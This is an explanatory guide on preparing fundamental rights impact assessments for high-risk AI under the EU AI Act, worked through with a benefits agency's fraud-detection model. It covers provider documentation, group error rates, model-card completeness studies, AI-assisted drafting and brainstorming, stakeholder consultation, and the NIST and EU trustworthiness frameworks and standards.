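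A small fraud-detection company may publish none of these. But if its product uses a large language model to read claimants' letters, the agency could learn from that model's system card which languages the developer tested.

None of these documents can replace the assessment, because the same model can have very different effects in two offices. One office might suspend payment at once while another keeps paying until an officer has read the file, and both could work from the same model card. Bogucka and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act focuses on a particular use of AI, rather than on a dataset or model by itself. They describe a use by its purpose, the AI's capability, the field, the deployer and the people subject to it.

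### What EU law requires the provider to write

Under Article 11 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must draw up technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into use, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its marked-up copy, lists the contents under nine headings. An assessor would most want to see:

- the main design choices, the assumptions about the people concerned, and what the system optimises for
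- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the test procedures and data, the measures of accuracy and of potentially discriminatory effects, and signed and dated test reports
- how accurate the system is for specific groups of people
- foreseeable unintended outcomes, and sources of risk to fundamental rights
- why the chosen performance measures suit this system.

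That would answer most of the agency's technical questions. But Article 11 requires the provider to write the file for national authorities and the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, not for customers, so the agency would have to negotiate access in its contract.

Some of the file may also have been written after the system was developed. The compliance experts interviewed for *AIReg-Bench* (2025), which tests how well language models assess compliance with the Act, saw technical documentation as central to their work. But some suggested that a company might compile it specifically for an assessment, from business records and interviews with staff. An explanation written afterwards can make an accidental choice look deliberate. The signed and dated test reports are harder to reconstruct, so they are the part most worth asking for.

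Customers receive the instructions for use required by Article 13. These must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and what could reduce it, known circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, the human oversight measures, and any maintenance the system needs. They must also cover the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", which the Act does not define.

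### How an error rate can get lost

Suppose the provider tests its finished model on 20,000 old claims, of which 19,000 were honest and 1,000 fraudulent. The model catches 600 of the frauds. It also flags 750 honest claims, and these false alarms are not evenly spread:

| Honest claims from | Number tested | Wrongly flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone parents | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 17,000 | 510 | 3% |
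| All claimants | 19,000 | 750 | about 4% |

The model is right about 18,850 of the 20,000 claims, so the provider can truthfully call it 94% accurate. A model that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate, which is one reason to ask why a provider chose a particular measure. The most important number for the agency's assessment is the 12%. Four documents have to report it in turn, and any of them could omit it.

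1. **The test record.** The provider can calculate the figure only if its data shows who is a lone parent and someone thinks to look. Otherwise the figure never exists.
2. **The technical documentation.** Annex IV calls for accuracy figures for specific groups but does not name the groups. A provider could report results by age and sex and leave out household type.
3. **The instructions for use.** The provider must declare the overall accuracy here. It can leave out the 12% if it decides that a breakdown is not appropriate, even if the breakdown is in the technical documentation.
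4. **The agency's assessment.** A hurried assessor may copy the headline figure and miss the breakdown. Or the assessor may copy the 12% correctly although it no longer applies, because the agency has lowered the score at which it flags a claim. A lower cut-off catches more fraud, but it also flags more honest people.

If the agency handles 30,000 honest claims from lone parents a year, a 12% rate means 3,600 wrongful suspensions. An assessor who knew only the 4% average would expect 1,200. Neither number can be calculated from the model's 94% accuracy alone.

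The agency can protect itself by writing the breakdown into the contract, along with the cut-off score the provider used in the test. It can also run the model on its own past claims, which is better because the provider may have tested on claimants from another region. For some groups, such a test requires sensitive data about ethnicity or health. The original Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council note that deployers' own actions can also cause bias, so the 2026 amendment extends this basis to deployers, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

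### What the provider and the deployer each know

Even complete documentation from the provider would leave out much of what matters to claimants. Article 9 of the EU AI Act limits the provider's risk management to risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. A high rate of false alarms is one of these risks. But when a family misses rent, it is mostly because the agency stops payment before an officer has read the file, and no change to the model would fix that. The provider could therefore comply fully with the Act without considering how long a suspension lasts.

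The provider may not know everything about its own product either. If it built the fraud model on another company's language model, it depends on that company for information about the language model's training data and known weaknesses. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

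Once the system is in use, the agency can learn things that the provider cannot. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system, report to the provider where relevant, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The agency could match those logs to the results of officers' checks to find out how many suspended claimants were honest and how long each went without money. These figures are better evidence than any test on old claims, but they become available only after the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is due, which is a good reason to treat the first version as provisional.

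Article 27(2) does not define the "similar cases" in which a deployer may rely on the provider's impact assessment. A sensible agency would reuse the provider's account of the purpose, data, model and tests, after checking that it has the same version and settings. It would write its own account of the claims process, the people affected and the route for complaints, because the provider's version would not describe the agency's own office.

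Under Article 11 of the Act, small and medium-sized enterprises, which include many companies that sell to public agencies, may supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. The 2026 amendment extends this to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the official definition of a medium-sized firm. The European Parliament and Council reason that these companies face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller firms and should not have to meet the full rules for large enterprises all at once. Bodies that carry out conformity assessments must accept the form.

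The concession applies only to the technical documentation, so a small provider still owes the agency full instructions for use. It still poses an indirect risk to claimants, for whom a wrong flag is just as harmful when the provider is small. If the form requires less detail about tests on particular groups, a small company has less reason to run those tests, and without them it has no figure like the 12% to give the agency.

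### How complete developers' documents are

The documentation that the EU AI Act will require is mainly for authorities, so there is little public evidence about it. Researchers have instead studied what developers publish voluntarily.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest check on large AI companies. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could respond before the scores became final.

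The companies scored 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, where they met 9 of 34 indicators on average. They did better on the model itself (14 of 30) and on its distribution and use (18 of 36). Most published many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test material overlapped with its training data, so an assessor cannot tell how much of a good score comes from the model having been trained on the test material.

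The average had been 58 a year earlier, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. But the two averages are hard to compare, because the team had replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged, made several stricter, and added companies it had not scored before. Half as many companies submitted their own reports, and companies that do so tend to score higher. Some of the decline is real, though. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

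The index measures what the public can see. A paying customer, especially a government with a large contract, may get more information. The index covers developers of general-purpose models, so it is relevant to the fraud model only if the provider built it on one of their models.

Studies of model cards also cover smaller developers. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 cards that were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, in July 2024. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated text from a set of 2,672 cards. Some copying is reasonable because many models on the site are slightly altered versions of others, but copied text cannot describe risks that the alterations introduced.

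Popular models have better cards, but even these lack some of what an impact assessment needs. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) selected 48 models with long, original cards in English from the 1,000 most popular on the site. All 48 cards gave the intended uses, but 19 gave no out-of-scope uses and 14 gave no performance results for individual factors. Forty-four lacked results for overlapping groups, such as lone parents with a disability, and 45 lacked decision thresholds, the cut-off scores at which a system acts. Many of these models generate text or images and have no cut-off, so a missing threshold is not always a fault, though it would be a serious one in the card for a fraud model.

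*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar pattern in 100 model cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation measures and computing needs, roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why the model produces a given output. Evidence on test results is less consistent, since *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that performance measures, safety and ethics contributed almost nothing to the completeness of the model cards in its dataset.

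Another study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), automatically generated an inventory of components and documentation for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models. The average inventory scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and model-card documentation was among the weakest parts. The score measures only whether information is present, so these documents are probably less useful to an assessor than the score implies.

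Some of these gaps exist because developers cannot foresee every use of a model, not because they are secretive. A developer who releases a model for anyone to download, for example, cannot know that an agency will use it to stop benefit payments. Whatever the cause, an assessor should expect the provider's documents to contain much better information about how the model works than about which people it fails.

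### Filling in the assessment automatically

Much of an assessment's opening part restates information from other documents, so people may want to have a language model write it. How well this works depends heavily on whether the model has to transfer existing information or supply missing information.

Language models can move information from existing documents into a new format fairly well. Toma and colleagues had a language model rearrange their 48 cards to fit a standard template. In the median case, 4.5% of the original items went missing. About a tenth of the sections needed correction because the model had added or misread something. Most of these errors were in descriptive sections, such as intended users and ethical considerations, where the model guessed at purposes the developer had never stated. Toma and colleagues considered the additions vague and mostly harmless. Such additions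 could do more harm in an impact assessment, because a guess about who should use a system can be read as a claim about what the provider approved.

The researchers then had a language model write new cards for the same 48 models from their technical files and research papers. A jury of other language models judged 26 of the new cards entirely correct, and the rest usually had one faulty section. Of the errors, 60% were mismatches with the cited source, such as a wrong dataset size. About 23% were plausible claims that no source supported. In one case, the system inferred a model's language specialism from its name. Nobody checked the jury's findings of error by hand, so these figures are approximate.

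Unsupported claims are more dangerous than wrong numbers. An assessor can check a number against its source but has no obvious reason to suspect a fluent sentence about "appropriate safeguards for vulnerable groups". Such a sentence also fills a gap that would have prompted a question to the provider.

A tool can reduce this risk by retrieving text that people have written. RiskRAG, a system by Rao and colleagues, drafts a risk report for a model from the 2,672 distinct risk sections and 649 news-reported AI incidents, and organises the risks by use. In a trial with 50 developers, 74% preferred its report to an ordinary model card for deciding whether to adopt a hiring model. In a second trial, with 115 developers, designers and media professionals, people who read the reports chose between models more cautiously. These trials support using such a tool to prompt people's thinking, but they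 do not show that its list of risks is complete.

The evidence is weakest on completeness. *PIA-Bench* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models the system descriptions from 73 privacy impact assessments by US federal agencies, without the agencies' analysis, and asked for up to ten risks in each case. The best model found about 42% of the risks the agencies had documented, and about 44% of its suggestions matched a documented risk. Across all five, the models missed 30% of the risks about security breaches and unauthorised access, but 91% of those about people's ability to see, correct or challenge the information an agency holds on them.

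For a claimant whose payment has stopped, the chance to challenge the decision may matter most. The result needs some caution, though, because Zheng and colleagues tested small or older models, and the strongest current ones may do considerably better. The researchers also treated the agencies' lists as the right answers, so a model got no credit for noticing a real risk the agency had overlooked.

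Commercial and public tools already produce reports for people trying to comply with the EU AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) compared eight of them on six scenarios. The average report length ranged from 46 to 1,023 words, depending on the tool. All eight gave a risk level and a list of obligations, but only four worked out whether the user was a provider, a deployer or something else. Since the obligations depend on that role, even a long report could list duties that don't apply to the agency using the tool.

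Automation looks more promising for finding documents than for drawing conclusions from them. For six companies in the transparency index, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average per company, the agent missed information the researchers had found for eight indicators and found information they had missed for 13. It did well when facts were scattered across many web pages and worse when it had to read a few documents closely. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and it often took an expert to recognize this.

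The benefits agency could use a language model in the same way, to search the provider's files and propose answers, quoting the passage that supports each one. If no passage supports an answer, the field should stay empty. If the field for the error rate among lone parents is empty, for example, the agency knows to ask the provider about it before signing the contract.

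## Finding out who may be affected and how

By this stage the benefits agency has a description of the model and of its own claims process. It now has to work out which people they could affect. Listing people before harms works best, because an assessor who begins with harms tends to picture only the person the model scores.

### Listing the people

ISO/IEC defines an "interested party" as anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. Belief matters in the benefits case because people who wrongly expect an investigation, and so never claim, still lose money.

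One practical method is to follow a claim through the agency and note who is involved at each point:

- The training data came from past claimants, including some whom investigators wrongly suspected.
- The model scores everyone who claims, whether or not it flags them.
- Officers read the flagged files and take the phone calls from people whose money has stopped.
- A suspension affects the claimant, then a partner and children, then the landlord, and then the food bank or advice charity that steps in.
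- Taxpayers gain from the fraud that officers stop and pay for the appeals that claimants win.

The people indirectly affected can outnumber the claimants. At the error rate in the provider's test, the agency would wrongly suspend 3,600 payments a year to lone parents. Every lone parent has at least one child, so if no family is flagged twice, at least 7,200 people would lose income, at least half of them children.

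The assessor can then consider how each of the four possible results of a score would affect each person. When the model flags an honest claim, the claimant loses money. When it passes an honest claim, the claimant may avoid a check they would have faced under random selection. When it passes a fraudulent claim, the taxpayer keeps paying. When it flags a fraudulent claim, the taxpayer saves money, but the claimant's innocent children lose the income too, a harm the assessor would miss by looking only at the model's mistakes.

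The assessment should describe each effect specifically enough for the agency to act on it. "Financial hardship" is too vague. A more useful entry would be "A lone parent waits five weeks for an officer to open the file, misses the rent and receives an eviction notice." From this, the agency can see that it could shorten the queue, keep paying during the wait, or write to the landlord.

### Starting from rights or from harms

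Most methods give the assessor a list to work from, either of rights or of harms and benefits.

The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's voluntary method, start from rights. For each right, the assessor considers whose enjoyment of it the system could weaken.

This approach is good at finding procedural harms. A claimant whose payments resume after a week may have lost little, but if the agency never explained the suspension, that is still a procedural harm. Rights carry legal weight, so the agency cannot simply offset a violation against its savings.

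However, a list of rights lacks detail. Listing a right to social assistance does not lead assessors to check whether benefit suspensions tend to fall just before rent is due. Mantelero calls the design of models for finding and assessing risks to rights the "elephant in the room" of the EU AI Act, because assessors have little experience of applying human rights assessments to AI. The Act's history helps explain this gap. It is mainly a product safety law, and the European Parliament secured the FRIA in negotiations over a Commission proposal that, in Mantelero's view, had not adequately built rights into its treatment of risk.

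Annex C of the ISO/IEC standard classifies harms and benefits by factors such as responsibility, transparency, fairness, reliability, safety, security and privacy. Most of these are properties of a system or an organisation, so the assessor has to work out how they affect people's lives. For example, poor reliability can lead to false alarms that stop someone's payments and cause them to miss their rent.

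Other taxonomies rely more on real incidents. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) draws on earlier taxonomies and a large collection of documented incidents. Experts helped refine its categories, and members of the public tested them by using them to label cases. An advantage of using incidents is that the harms have really happened. But a collection only includes harms that somebody notices and reports, so it is unlikely to capture harm to people who quietly stop claiming benefits.

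The two approaches produce quite different entries for the fraud model:

| Person | Starting from rights | Starting from harms and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest claimant whose payment stops | Social assistance; reasons for the decision and a way to challenge it; equal treatment, if some groups face more false alarms | Lost income, debt and stress |
| Family that depends on the payment | Rights of the child; respect for home and family life | Missed meals, eviction, a change of school |
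| Caseworker | Fair working conditions, but little else | Pressure to agree with the score, loss of skill, angry callers; less time spent on files with nothing wrong |
| Taxpayer | Very little, since nobody has a right to a cheaper benefits system | Money saved on fraud, less the cost of wrongful suspensions and appeals |

The harms column is fuller, especially for the caseworker and the taxpayer. But listing savings and evictions in the same column may lead an agency to subtract one from the other and conclude that the system is worthwhile on balance. A sensible order is to use the taxonomy to find effects, then go through the rights to mark those that savings cannot justify. An EU agency has to consider rights anyway, so only the taxonomy is optional, but it is worth the extra afternoon of work.

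### Failures and foreseeable misuse

The assessor also has to consider the effects of faults, including those outside the model. Software might attach a score to the wrong person because two claimants share a name, and that person may struggle to prove the error. Officers might also fall behind, so that a suspension meant to last one week lasts six for everyone the model flags.

People can misuse a system without bad intentions. ISO/IEC defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that the developer or provider did not intend, but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". An officer with 60 files to clear in a day may treat a high score as proof of fraud. A manager short of a savings target may lower the score at which the agency flags a claim. The assessor can predict both without knowing anything about the individuals, and can ask officers which shortcuts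 they already take.

The definition covers only intended users. It leaves out a fraudster who learns which answers produce a low score, and a thief who steals the scores and threatens to publish them. The agency has to consider these people separately, as security risks.

Systems can also do harm while working properly. In *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposed a process for AI built on health data. Developers describe a best case, in which the system works as designed, and a worst case, in which something goes wrong. The Institute chose these easy prompts partly for developers who are new to discussing ethics. But a team that took them literally would look for harm only in malfunctions, and would overlook the fraudulent claimant's children and the honest people whom an accurate, well-publicised model frightens away from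 claiming. The Institute's template partly makes up for this with separate prompts on matters such as health inequality and surveillance.

### Asking the people affected

Staff can work out much of this at their desks. They are less likely to guess that a claimant who gets a letter on a Friday evening has nobody to call until Monday, after the rent payment has bounced.

The agency can choose from several ways of asking:

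- A survey reaches many people cheaply. It could show how many suspended claimants missed the rent, but only if the agency already knew to ask about rent.
- Interviews let claimants raise problems that nobody at the agency had thought of. A dozen interviews cannot show how common those problems are.
- In a workshop or citizens' jury, a small group hears from the developers and independent experts, questions them and reaches a view. This takes more time and money, and the result depends heavily on who is in the room.
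- A standing panel meets repeatedly, so its members learn how the system works and can check whether the agency kept its promises. Amsterdam consulted a standing council of benefit recipients and their advocates on its welfare pilot.

The Ada Lovelace Institute found a consensus in the literature that public participation is an important part of an impact assessment, but little agreement on what it should involve. Recruiting participants is also difficult. One person at a small health company told the Institute's researchers that patients had no obvious reason to talk to a firm of its size.

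Organisations can also consult without reaching the people most at risk. ISO/IEC suggests making someone responsible for contact with interested parties, such as research, sales, security and legal staff, and labour representatives. Labour representatives could speak for the caseworkers, but claimants would be covered only by the phrase "other relevant interested parties".

People disagree about whether consultation is worthwhile when participants cannot change the design. The objection is that it takes up claimants' time and gives the agency good publicity. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns of "participation washing", in which an organisation presents people's views in a way that plays down their concerns. For example, the agency could list a claimant who told it to scrap the model as one of 40 people consulted, without recording the objection. The institute cites a 2020 paper by Mona Sloane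 and colleagues on the limits of participation in machine learning.

The case for consultation is that people can provide useful information even if they have no vote on the decision. If a claimant explains why letters sent on Fridays cause problems, the agency can send them on Mondays instead. Participants in early workshops can also raise objections while developers still have time to respond.

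Both sides have a point, because an agency can use consultation to gather facts or to seek consent. It can gather facts without giving participants any power, as long as it asks before it signs the contract. But participants who have no power over the decision have not consented to it, and the agency should not claim that they have. Two inexpensive rules would prevent much of the abuse. Participants should approve the written account of what they said, and the agency should publicly answer each objection, including those it rejects.

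### An early design for health data

The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal was meant to connect participants to someone with real power. It concerned the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of chest X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans from across the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Companies and researchers who wanted to use the images, for example to train a model that detects heart tumours, would have to apply and complete an impact assessment before getting access.

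The process had seven steps. The applicants would first spend three to five hours working through a template of likely effects, who might be harmed, and what could reduce the harm. A data access committee would reject careless or incomplete applications. Patients and members of the public would then discuss the remaining projects in workshops, and the applicants would revise their assessments in response. The committee would decide whether to release the data. Finally, the completed assessments would go online, and the applicants would revisit them when their projects changed.

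For the workshops, the Institute recommended a paid panel of 25 to 30 people from groups that such consultations often miss. Each application would have one workshop, attended by eight to 12 panellists. The developers would present their project and answer questions, and two independent experts would help the panellists test the claims. A rapporteur would write an account of the discussion, which the panellists would check before it went to the committee.

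The committee, not the panel, could refuse a developer access to NHS scans, but it would read the panel's account alongside the developer's. That makes it harder for a developer to hide an objection. Refusal was a limited sanction, though, because the company could look for data elsewhere. A benefits agency would find this arrangement hard to copy because no outside committee controls something the agency needs, so the agency would be judging its own project.

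An earlier version had applicants run their own workshops. The Institute dropped this because small firms lacked the money and skills, and because applicants would have an incentive to soften criticism. It wanted a central organiser independent of both the applicants and the NHS, yet gave the job to the NHS AI Lab, which was part of the NHS. The Lab had less to gain from any single application than the applicant did, but its purpose was to speed up the adoption of AI in health care.

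The workshops would also be hard to scale. Twenty applications a year would require filling 160 to 240 workshop places, so each panellist would have to attend roughly five to ten workshops. The Lab suggested holding workshops only for priority applications if numbers were high. The Institute resisted because this would mean guessing in advance which projects were risky, which was what the panel was meant to find out.

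The design drew on a literature review and 20 interviews, according to techUK's *Event round-up*, and the Institute was clear that nobody had yet tried it. Ipsos (2022), in slides for a public dialogue with the NHS AI Lab, gave spring 2022 as the start of a trial. NHS England listed the existing National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database among the places where the trial was under way. The Lab lasted from 2019 to 2024, according to *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, an evaluation of three national programmes. The design is carefully reasoned, but no results from the trial appear to be public, and there is no evidence on whether panellists found harms that developers had missed, or whether the committee refused anyone because of those harms.

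### Brainstorming with and without AI

The first list of effects usually comes from a team brainstorming together, even where a panel will meet later. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, tested whether AI helps such a team. They ran ten workshops in England, in which a total of 54 people played developers at the company making the system. Teams considered either a chatbot that offers companionship and emotional support or a medical system that monitors kidney patients and helps allocate kidneys for transplant.

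The study included two structured methods, the Futures Wheel and Empathy Mapping. In a Futures Wheel, the team writes a development in the middle of a page and surrounds it with a ring of consequences, then adds further rings for the consequences of those. For the fraud model, "the agency suspends payment on a high score" might lead to missed rent, and missed rent might lead landlords to refuse tenants on benefits. A team adds a consequence only if everyone finds it plausible, which keeps out wild guesses but could also exclude something that only one member has experienced. In Empathy Mapping, the team chooses a person and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Each team had to choose one person they could relate to and one they could not.

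Teams working on the chatbot used a Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping or a blank page, each with and without AI. The two structured methods did clearly better than the blank page, so Govers and colleagues did not use the blank page for the kidney system.

They had designed the AI tool in five earlier workshops with 28 other people. The first version offered ideas unasked, which participants found intrusive, and one called it "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. It could offer hints, refine ideas, group notes by theme and find real incidents similar to a risk on the board. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which newer models have since surpassed.

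| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits listed | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks listed | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations listed | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Plausibility of risks (1–5) | 3.86 | 3.56 | 3.70 | 3.65 |
| Severity of risks (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.30 | 3.51 | 3.53 |
| Participants' confidence in assessing risk (1–5) | 3.80 | 3.03 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
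| Participants' anxiety (1–5) | 1.77 | 2.47 | 2.71 | 2.81 |

With AI, teams listed 48% more entries for the chatbot. For the kidney system, the counts show a 41% increase, although Govers and colleagues give 22% in their text. Most of the extra entries were benefits and mitigations. Only 16 of the 79 extra entries for the chatbot were risks, and four of the 40 for the kidney system. An agency that wants to know whom it might hurt can therefore expect a smaller gain than the totals suggest.

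Five people from a pool of 90 rated each entry. Everyone in the pool worked in law or AI engineering and used AI regularly. For the chatbot, entries from the AI-assisted teams scored higher on six of eight measures, including plausibility, likelihood and the effectiveness of mitigations, but Govers and colleagues found no general gain in uniqueness or novelty. For the kidney system, only the distinctiveness of the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations improved. They also noticed that the risks people came up with themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's mostly concerned what the model could or could not do. A tool like this might readily suggest to a benefits agency the risk of false alarms, but not the risk that landlords stop accepting claimants.

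The teams that used AI to assess the chatbot also reported feeling more in control, more confident and less anxious, and were more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. None of these measures changed significantly for the kidney system. The change among the chatbot teams may not be an improvement, since people who assess a risky product should perhaps stay a little anxious about it. One participant admitted that the team became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short.

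The experiment was small, with only one team for each combination of method and AI (six for the chatbot and four for the kidney system). An unusually good team could account for part of any difference, however many people rated its ideas. A stronger model might also do better on the kidney system. Participants only imagined the lives of the people affected. All of them had degrees, and they weren't required to have waited for a transplant.

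The participants preferred to come up with their own ideas first and turned to the AI when they got stuck or ran short of time. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. They were happiest to let it sort the notes. Officers at the benefits agency could likewise write their own list first, ask the AI which people or effects are missing, and then show the result to claimants, who can correct both the officers' entries and the AI's.

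## Trustworthiness characteristics and what they contribute

The benefits agency has now listed the people its fraud model could affect and how it could help or hurt them. How likely those effects are depends partly on the model's properties, such as how often it makes mistakes, how easily a thief could copy the scores, and whether an officer can find out why a claim scored high. Standards bodies group these properties under the term "trustworthiness".

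ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A system's trustworthiness therefore depends on whose expectations count. The fraud model could save money, as the finance ministry expects, but fail a claimant who expects the agency to pay an honest claim on time. The expectations also have to be specific enough to check. Nobody can verify a promise to treat claimants with respect until the agency replaces it with a specific commitment, such as "an officer opens every flagged file within five working days".

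An impact assessment helps with both parts of the definition. When the agency talks to claimants, it learns what they expect and can write those expectations down in a form that someone can check. The results of those checks go back into the assessment as evidence of how likely each harm is.

### The seven characteristics in the US framework

The best-known American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, which publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of that framework, gives seven characteristics:

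- valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and keeps doing so over time under the expected conditions
- safe: under defined conditions, it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorised users, and withstands attacks and unexpected changes or recovers from them
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results
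- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how the system works and what its output means
- privacy-enhanced: it protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for example by limiting what others can observe about them
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the people responsible deal with harmful bias and discrimination.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other trustworthiness characteristics. For example, a fraud detection model that cannot distinguish fraudulent from honest activity is not useful, even if it protects people's data well.

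Transparency, explainability and interpretability are easy to confuse. For a claimant whose payment has stopped, transparency covers what happened, which is that a model scored the claim and the score stopped the payment. Explainability covers how the model reached the score, perhaps by comparing the claim with five years of earlier ones. Interpretability covers why this claim scored high, for instance because the declared rent changed twice in a month, and only with that information would the claimant know to send in the new lease.

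For fairness, NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without anyone being prejudiced. Systemic bias comes from institutions and society, such as when investigators have always checked some neighbourhoods more than others. Computational and statistical bias comes from data and algorithms, such as when the training data contains too few claims from a small group. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people use the output, such as when an officer treats a high score as proof, which a test of the model alone would miss. According to NIST, a system free of all three can still be unfair if people with disabilities cannot use it.

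NIST is revising the framework and released a draft of version 2.0 on 9 December 2026 (NIST, 2026). The draft has "Super Intelligence" in its title because that is the Trump administration's new name for AI. gHale (2026) reports in *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* that the draft keeps the framework's overall structure, adds material on generative AI and AI agents, and should require no significant changes from organisations that already use version 1.0. The public can comment until 8 February 2027.

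NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes fairness as including concerns for "equality and equity". A notice on the document records that a White House plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, so the definition of fairness is the one to compare when the final text appears. A change of wording could affect whether an organisation thinks it has to check how many lone parents a model wrongly flags, though it would not change that number.

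### The seven requirements in the EU guidelines

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines that set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

| EU requirement | What it covers | Nearest NIST characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed choices about the system, and humans supervise it | None of its own |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reliability, resistance to attack, a fallback plan | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
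| Privacy and data governance | Protection of personal data, good-quality data, control over who can see it | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Records of how the system works, explanations, telling people that they are dealing with AI | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving the people affected | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
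| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on the environment, social life and democracy | None of its own |
| Accountability | Audits, reporting of harms, openness about trade-offs, redress | Accountable and transparent |

The lists share most of their technical content but divide it differently. NIST splits robustness and safety into three characteristics, while the EU group separates accountability from transparency. NIST partly covers the two EU requirements that have no direct counterpart in its list, since it mentions human intervention under safety and says a safe system does not endanger the environment. But an agency that worked only from NIST's headings could easily overlook whether officers have time to disagree with the model, or how secret scoring affects trust in public services.

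The EU requirements include actions for people to take as well as properties a system should have. Under human agency and oversight, the guidelines call for a fundamental rights impact assessment where a system could harm those rights, and under accountability they call for accessible redress. An impact assessment is therefore part of trustworthiness in the EU scheme. NIST instead treats impacts separately from the trustworthiness characteristics, and advises organisations to base a decision to deploy on those characteristics together with the system's risks, impacts, costs and benefits.

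### The European standards

Neither list is binding, but the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure many of the same properties. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed technical standards. When the EU's Official Journal cites one of these standards, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, reports that the two bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 in development. Most of those an impact assessor would want were still among the 35:

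| Subject | Document | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published; cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for comment, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft on sale in Germany, September 2026 |
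| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | Technical report, not yet numbered | In development, July 2026 |

The Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) that the quality management standard is the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. The standard concerns how a provider organises its work, so a provider could follow it without deciding how many false alarms are too many.

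The rest is late. According to its catalogue entry, the logging draft, part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), reached the comment stage more than 15 months after the due date. Publication is planned for 30 May 2027, about six months before providers' duties begin. CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) reached the comment stage in the same month as the logging draft. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work.

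The plan for the trustworthiness framework has also changed. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian catalogue entry, lists part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", while the Luxembourg list has "Transparency". The scope in the Serbian entry includes a method for adapting general requirements to particular stakeholders, fields and applications. No such method appears in the scope statements of the logging draft or of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German entry for the part on human oversight. If the final standards lack one too, each deployer will have to work out what the general requirements mean for its own clients, which is much of what an impact assessment does.

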